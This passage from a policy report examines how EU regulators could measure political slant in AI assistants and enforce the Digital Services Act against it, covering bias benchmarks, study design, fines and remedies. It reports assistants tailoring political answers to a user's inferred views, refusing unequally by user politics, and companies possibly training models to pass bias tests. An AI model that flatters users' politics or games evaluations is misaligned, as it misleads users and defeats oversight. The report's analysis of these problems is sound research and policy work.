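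Users may not all receive the same slant. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. If a model leans towards one party and personalisation leans towards each user's own, the two effects would reinforce each other for that party's supporters and partly cancel out for the other party's. The average opinion might hardly change, even if the two groups moved further apart.

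### What study would settle the matter

A convincing study would randomly give consenting users a balanced assistant or one with a mild, realistic lean, and follow them for at least a year. Each month, researchers would survey users' opinions on several subjects, outside the assistant, and record how often those subjects came up. They would then remove the lean and keep surveying, since only that would show how much of the shift lasts. Participants would also report their other news sources, so that researchers could see whether opposing views weaken the effect.

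With a simple comparison, the study would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as Kalla's estimate. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions might halve that number. The study would also raise an ethical problem, because participants could agree to use an assistant that might be slanted, but telling them the direction of the slant would spoil the result.

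Providers could make a cheaper version possible by giving a new model or system prompt to a random half of users some months before the rest, so that researchers could survey both halves. The DSA's data-access rules might help approved researchers learn which users had received the change early, although they would still have to recruit people to answer questions about their politics. If the two groups' opinions stopped diverging after a few weeks, the worry about cumulative slant would be much weaker. If the gap was still growing after a year, even a very small weekly effect would be serious for an assistant with a hundred million users.

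## Whether a regulator could measure slant, prove a breach and order a remedy

To act on slant, a regulator must show that an assistant leans, prove that the provider broke a legal duty, and find an order that helps without replacing the company's politics with the state's. It does not have to wait for a year-long study of opinions. Showing a lean is easier than many sceptics suppose, as long as the result does not have to be a single number.

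### Four baselines

Companies mostly measure slant against a baseline of equal treatment for mirrored requests. A tester asks an assistant to argue for a policy, then against it, and checks whether the two answers are equally thorough. The tester does not have to know which side is right, but someone has to choose which pairs of positions should get equal treatment. Few people would want equal effort for the claims that vaccines cause autism and that they do not. The test also provides little evidence of how the assistant answers someone who asks a question without requesting an argument for either side.

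Another baseline is the public's median view, taken from surveys or votes. It has some democratic appeal, though it differs between countries and changes over time, and a majority can be wrong about facts. Expert consensus works better for factual questions, such as whether human activity warms the climate, but it can't settle how much a country should pay to slow the warming. Researchers can also ask users from different parties whether an answer favours one side. Users notice tone and emphasis that a scoring sheet may miss, but they may call an accurate answer biased because they dislike it.

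Suppose an assistant says that most economists think a carbon tax cuts emissions cheaply, and adds that the tax raises fuel bills. Economists would probably accept this answer. In a country where most voters oppose the tax, the answer is some way from the median view, and supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the answer is fair. Nobody could apply the mirrored test without also asking the assistant for the case against the tax.

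### What the main tests found

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An OpenAI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

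OpenAI also scored a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That rate is low partly because few conversations concern politics. If one answer in a hundred were political (an invented share), up to 1 percent of the political answers could be biased. Counting biased answers is also a poor way to find cumulative slant, because an answer can lean too slightly for a grader to notice. OpenAI left web search out of the test, although the Commission counted users of the search function when it designated ChatGPT.

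The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of answers was equally helpful. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts 92 percent of the time, which lessens the suspicion raised by a company grading its rivals with its own model. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer, while polite and neutral, had not done what the user asked.

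Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking the public to judge it. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived lean. The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is the most persuasive part of this result, because one side's resentment can't easily explain it.

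A regulator could still reach the opposite conclusion about a company by choosing a different test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also uses opposed pairs, but scores how consistent a model's tone and helpfulness are within each pair.

| Model | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Average consistency, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 62.7% |
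| Grok 4 | 96% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 44.4% |

The percentages measure different things, so only the rankings are comparable. GPT-5 ranks last of the four models in Anthropic's test and first in the other.

Measured slant also depends on the type of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from a Swiss voting aid and found that they generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries. Most of these models agreed most often with centre and centre-right parties. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 97.9 percent of the time and Grok 60.4 percent. Grok supported only three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates, which looks more like caution than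 ideology. The models may have learned some of the referendum results in training, so a close match with the voters does not prove centrist judgement.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) tested eight open models on 300 variations of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but changing the wording of the instructions, the language or the answer format shifted the results considerably.

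### How answers depend on the user

Assistants also adapt their answers to the person who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put American survey questions to six leading models. On the 500 questions that most divide the parties, 70 to 77 percent of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less.

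Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe who was probably asking the unmodified questions, and 94 percent of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. An official who runs a multiple-choice test from a new account may therefore be measuring how the assistant treats officials rather than ordinary users.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) came closer to ordinary use, with 7,500 scripted conversations in which users revealed their politics through small talk. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 percent of its answers and moved towards the user's view. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Gemma, an open model from Google, never took a position. Many researchers score a refusal as the midpoint of the scale, which would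 make most of the six systems look centrist and hide differences in which users they answer.

For climate change, Timoneda used scientific consensus as the baseline. Grok averaged 9.64 out of 10 when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical. This is a fairly clear failure, because the evidence is the same for every user. No similar standard exists for abortion, but a tester can still show that the system treats users unequally.

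Measured slant may also depend on the country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election, and only Grok's answers were tied between the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. In a similar American test, every model leaned towards the Democrats. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests both concentrate on American politics, so neither can show how an assistant treats Swedish or Hungarian parties.

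A useful official test would examine the product that the public uses, in each national language, with realistic users as well as anonymous ones. It would report refusals separately and compare the results with several baselines. Such a test could give fairly strong evidence that an assistant treats some users differently or has changed over time, but much weaker evidence that it is biased in an absolute sense.

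### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no developer can achieve full neutrality. A moderate position between left and right is itself political, and refusing to take sides favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict the consequences of its answers. The training data and the people who rate answers also have leanings.

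However, neutrality can be a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, an assistant can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its lean. Across all its answers, a developer can treat every user alike, match each user's politics, or disclose the system's overall lean. The market can also offer assistants with different leanings.

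Each method has a drawback. Refusing to answer avoids bias but leaves the user without help, and presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. The methods can also conflict, since an assistant that matches each user's politics cannot treat every user alike. A regulator that demanded "neutrality" without defining it would therefore leave companies guessing. Legislators would have to choose an approximation of neutrality, or let each company choose one and hold the company to it.

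The impossibility argument therefore rules out a rule requiring perfect neutrality, but not every rule that involves measurement. Regulators limit noise without defining perfect silence, for example. The comparison is imperfect, because people who disagree about immigration may not accept the same test questions, whereas both sides in a dispute over factory noise usually accept the same meter.

### What the Commission would have to prove

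The DSA penalises a poor risk assessment or response, not the slant itself, so the Commission could prove a breach of Article 34 from the company's own documents without showing that anyone had changed their mind.

Recent cases have taken this form. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. In preliminary findings against Meta, the Commission called its assessment of children under 13 on its services "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would be vulnerable if its first assessment relied on an American test run without web search and ignored published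 studies of European elections.

Effects on opinion matter more if the Commission alleges that a company did too little, because measures under Article 35 must be proportionate to the risk. If a company has found a slight lean and corrected part of it, the Commission would need some reason to think the rest is serious. The experiments on users give general evidence that slanted answers can persuade people, and also that the effect in ordinary use may be very small. They do not show how a particular version of ChatGPT affected voters in a particular country.

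### How many people a study would need

Suppose that half the public supports a policy and that a slanted assistant raises support to 51 percent. Researchers randomly divide people into two equal groups, give one of them the slanted assistant, and later compare their answers to a yes-or-no question. For each group, they need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

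people. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call its power.

For proportions of 0.50 and 0.51, the expression in square brackets is 0.4999 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so the study needs about 39,200 people in each group, or 78,400 in total. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number, so a two-point shift requires about 9,800 people in each group and a half-point shift about 157,000 in each. If 30 percent of participants dropped out during a long study of the one-point shift, researchers would have to recruit about 56,000 people for each group. Kalla's eight-week experiment had 3,160 participants in total. Using a detailed attitude scale would reduce the number needed, but the study would still be large.

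The calculation also assumes random assignment, which an authority investigating past conduct will rarely have. People who choose Grok probably differ politically from people who choose Claude before they use either one, and a larger sample does not remove that difference.

A regulator can prove a small lean in an assistant's answers far more cheaply than a small effect on the public. Both tests need large samples, but a program can collect answers without recruiting anyone. To find out whether a new version favours one side in 51 percent of its answers when the old one did so in 50 percent, a tester needs about 39,200 answers from each version. The answers must cover many subjects, because repeating one question thousands of times reveals little about the others.

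### Private chats, changing models and shared leans

Nobody outside the company sees most conversations with an assistant. A newspaper's critics can read every issue, but a user who receives a balanced answer cannot know that another user received a partisan one. Scripted users can imitate someone with a short history on the assistant, but not someone with two years of saved conversations. Case C, the concealed lean tailored to each user, would therefore be the hardest to find.

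Evidence can also disappear when a company replaces a model. In the 2026 consistency test, GPT-5 scored 64.7 percent, GPT-5.2 43.0 and GPT-5.5 57.2. If an authority opened a case over GPT-5.2, OpenAI could reply that it had already replaced that version. Grok 3 is no longer available for new tests, so Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because the conversations from February 2026 had been saved. The two versions had similar average positions on abortion (5.10 and 4.72 on a scale from 0 to 10, with refusals scored as 5), but Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberal users while still accommodating conservatives.

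A model's behaviour can change without a change of name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same developer interface, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The study did not concern politics, but it shows why an authority needs to record exactly when it ran each test, and why a company's report on last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's. The law firm Slaughter and May expects frequent updates to make risk assessment more demanding for AI providers than for traditional platforms, with little guidance to draw on.

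Slant is also harder to regulate when assistants from different companies share it. Barmettler found that leading models from different families agreed on 92.3 percent of the Swiss questionnaire by one measure, compared with 88.6 percent for politicians within the same party. If all the popular assistants lean the same way, researchers cannot learn much by comparing their users, and nobody can say which company moved public opinion. Each company could also defend its assistant as normal for the industry. That defence would not excuse a designated service from assessing its own risks, but it would weaken the argument that one provider should do more than the rest.

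### What audits and researchers could supply

The yearly audit under Article 37 is most useful for checking what the company did. Auditors could examine the history of system prompts, the instructions given to raters and the test results the company chose not to publish. In case B, where the owner orders the slant, they might find the order. But the company selects the auditor, within the DSA's limits. Auditors could also confirm that OpenAI followed its own testing method without deciding whether that method was good.

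Article 40's right to publicly accessible data hardly helps outside researchers study private chats, so they would have to request internal data from OpenAI, with the Irish regulator's approval. A provider can ask the regulator to change the request if disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a security problem.

OpenAI has already run an automated grader over real conversations and published only the total. Approved researchers could ask the company to repeat this with their own scoring rules and to separate the results by language, subject and use of memory. This would be better than requesting millions of chat transcripts, because people tell assistants about their health, families and politics.

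Even full access to the company's records would show what its assistant wrote, but not what users would have believed without it. Article 40 covers only designated services, so it gives no access to conversations in Claude or the separate Gemini app. Designated services may also obstruct access, as X did with researchers.

The Commission has stronger powers than the researchers do. It can demand explanations of algorithms, inspect a company's premises and order the company to keep documents. A working copy of each model and its system prompt would be the most valuable thing to keep. It is unclear whether a model counts as a "document", so the Commission should state in its order that models are included.

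### Who can act and how large the fines are

Only the Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, the Commission's AI Office is also the main supervisor of assistants whose developer also makes the general-purpose model behind them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. National authorities generally remain responsible for assistants built on another company's model.

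| Rules | Main authority for the leading assistants | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| DSA risk duties | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | AI Office | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| AI Act duties for model makers | AI Office | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
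| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National consumer authorities | Set nationally, but at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned in coordinated EU cases |

Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, one institution has most of the power. This means companies don't have to answer to 27 authorities with different ideas of balance. But commissioners are politicians nominated by national governments, and they have their own interest in what assistants tell voters about the EU. Germany's independent media authorities would not have that interest, but they cannot enforce the DSA's risk duties.

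### The enforcement record

No DSA decision up to early December 2026 appears to have penalised a company for failing to reduce a risk from lawful political content. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's incomplete advertising repository, its obstruction of researchers, and its blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which the Commission considered deceptive. None of those breaches depended on the political content of a post. The €200 million fine on Temu concerned illegal products.

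The best-known election case, against TikTok, is still open. The Commission began proceedings in December 2024, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election's first round, which Călin Georgescu had won. In DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier says the Commission is asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence. He said in October 2026 that the aim was to ensure that the result reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should win. The Romanian authorities had reported disinformation campaigns, allegedly amplified by networks of bots. A decision against TikTok would therefore show that the Commission can enforce the DSA over an election, but it would not establish that an honest yet slanted answer is a risk that a company must reduce.

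The case closest to cumulative slant concerns mental health rather than politics. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objects that the feed keeps showing similar videos to people who watch content about sadness, isolation or body image. A single sad video is lawful and probably harmless, so the alleged harm comes from repetition. The Commission criticised both TikTok's assessment and its measures. If it confirms the finding, supporters of regulation could cite it as proof that the DSA covers harm that builds up from lawful material. To apply it to slant, they would still have to argue that slant damages civic discourse, and nobody has defined that damage, whereas doctors can diagnose damage to mental health.

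A case against Meta shows how slowly such a precedent might come. The Commission opened it in April 2024, partly to examine Meta's practice of giving political content less visibility in its feeds. This is probably the closest the Commission has come to examining how a company treats lawful political content. The preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 concern only scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now inspect the file and reply before any final decision. If a case against ChatGPT opened in early 2027 and moved at the same speed, preliminary findings would arrive in the second half of 2029, by which time the model under investigation would be long out of date.

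### American pressure on enforcement

The US government has made these cases riskier to bring. In December 2025, soon after the fine on X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP and Spotify among others. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

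The pressure has not stopped enforcement against American companies, as the December 2026 findings against Meta show, but it may have influenced which cases the Commission pursues first. Most recent cases concern children, scams and illegal goods, and few American politicians want to defend fraudulent advertisements. The Commission would have good reason to choose such cases anyway, because the harm is easier to prove. A case about ChatGPT's answers on immigration would be easier for critics to call censorship, because it would involve an American company, lawful speech and a disputed baseline.

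### Possible orders

The Commission's usual remedies change how a company works and leave open what anyone may say, which is encouraging for anyone who doesn't want a regulator to prescribe opinions. In the scam case, the Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, use the best available scientific evidence in its risk assessments and train its human reviewers. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* records an agreement about reporting tools and complaints. Orders about slant could follow the same pattern, though some would come closer to prescribing a view than others.

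| Order | Does it prescribe a view? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test for lean and publish the results | No, if the company reports several baselines | The company may train its model to pass |
| Disclose system prompts and any instructed slant | No | It does not reveal a lean that nobody intended |
| Improve a process, such as approval of prompt changes | No | A careful process can still produce slanted answers |
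| Let users switch off personalised political answers | No | Few users change settings |
| Treat mirrored requests alike | Partly, because someone must choose the pairs | It may give weak claims the same standing as strong ones |
| Move the answers towards a set midpoint | Yes | The authority decides what balance is |

An order to test would help most in case A, the unintended lean. Timoneda proposes reporting four things for each topic: how many users receive an answer, whether receiving one depends on their politics, whether the position in the answer changes with their politics, and what a refusal conveys. These figures would have shown Claude's unequal refusals and Grok's change between versions, and none of them requires an official position on abortion. To limit bias in the questions, the authority could invite rival parties to submit them and keep some secret until the test. Secret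 questions would also make it harder for a company to train for the test.

In case B, disclosure and process requirements would do more. The authority could require two people to approve any political change to the system prompt and to record the date and reason. xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes after the "white genocide" episode in May 2025, and a binding order would let the Commission check whether such a promise had been kept. An owner could still approve a slanted instruction, but there would be a record of the approval. For case C, the best order would stop the assistant from using the user's profile in political answers, or at least let users see what it has inferred about their politics.

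An order to change the answers is appealing because a simple instruction can help: Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that users perceived less slant in models that had been told to be neutral. But if the Commission imposed that instruction, the company would have to adjust its assistant until it passed some test, so the choice of test would determine the answers. The least intrusive order would require equal treatment of mirrored requests, especially if it covered only plain requests such as writing a speech for each of two parties in parliament. It would become more intrusive as the authority extended it to scientific claims or to parties that oppose democracy.

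A company might run every test, publish results that show a clear lean, and decide to keep it. The Commission could then require a notice in each political conversation and a new assessment after every update. Most other orders would dictate the views the assistant expresses on the subject.
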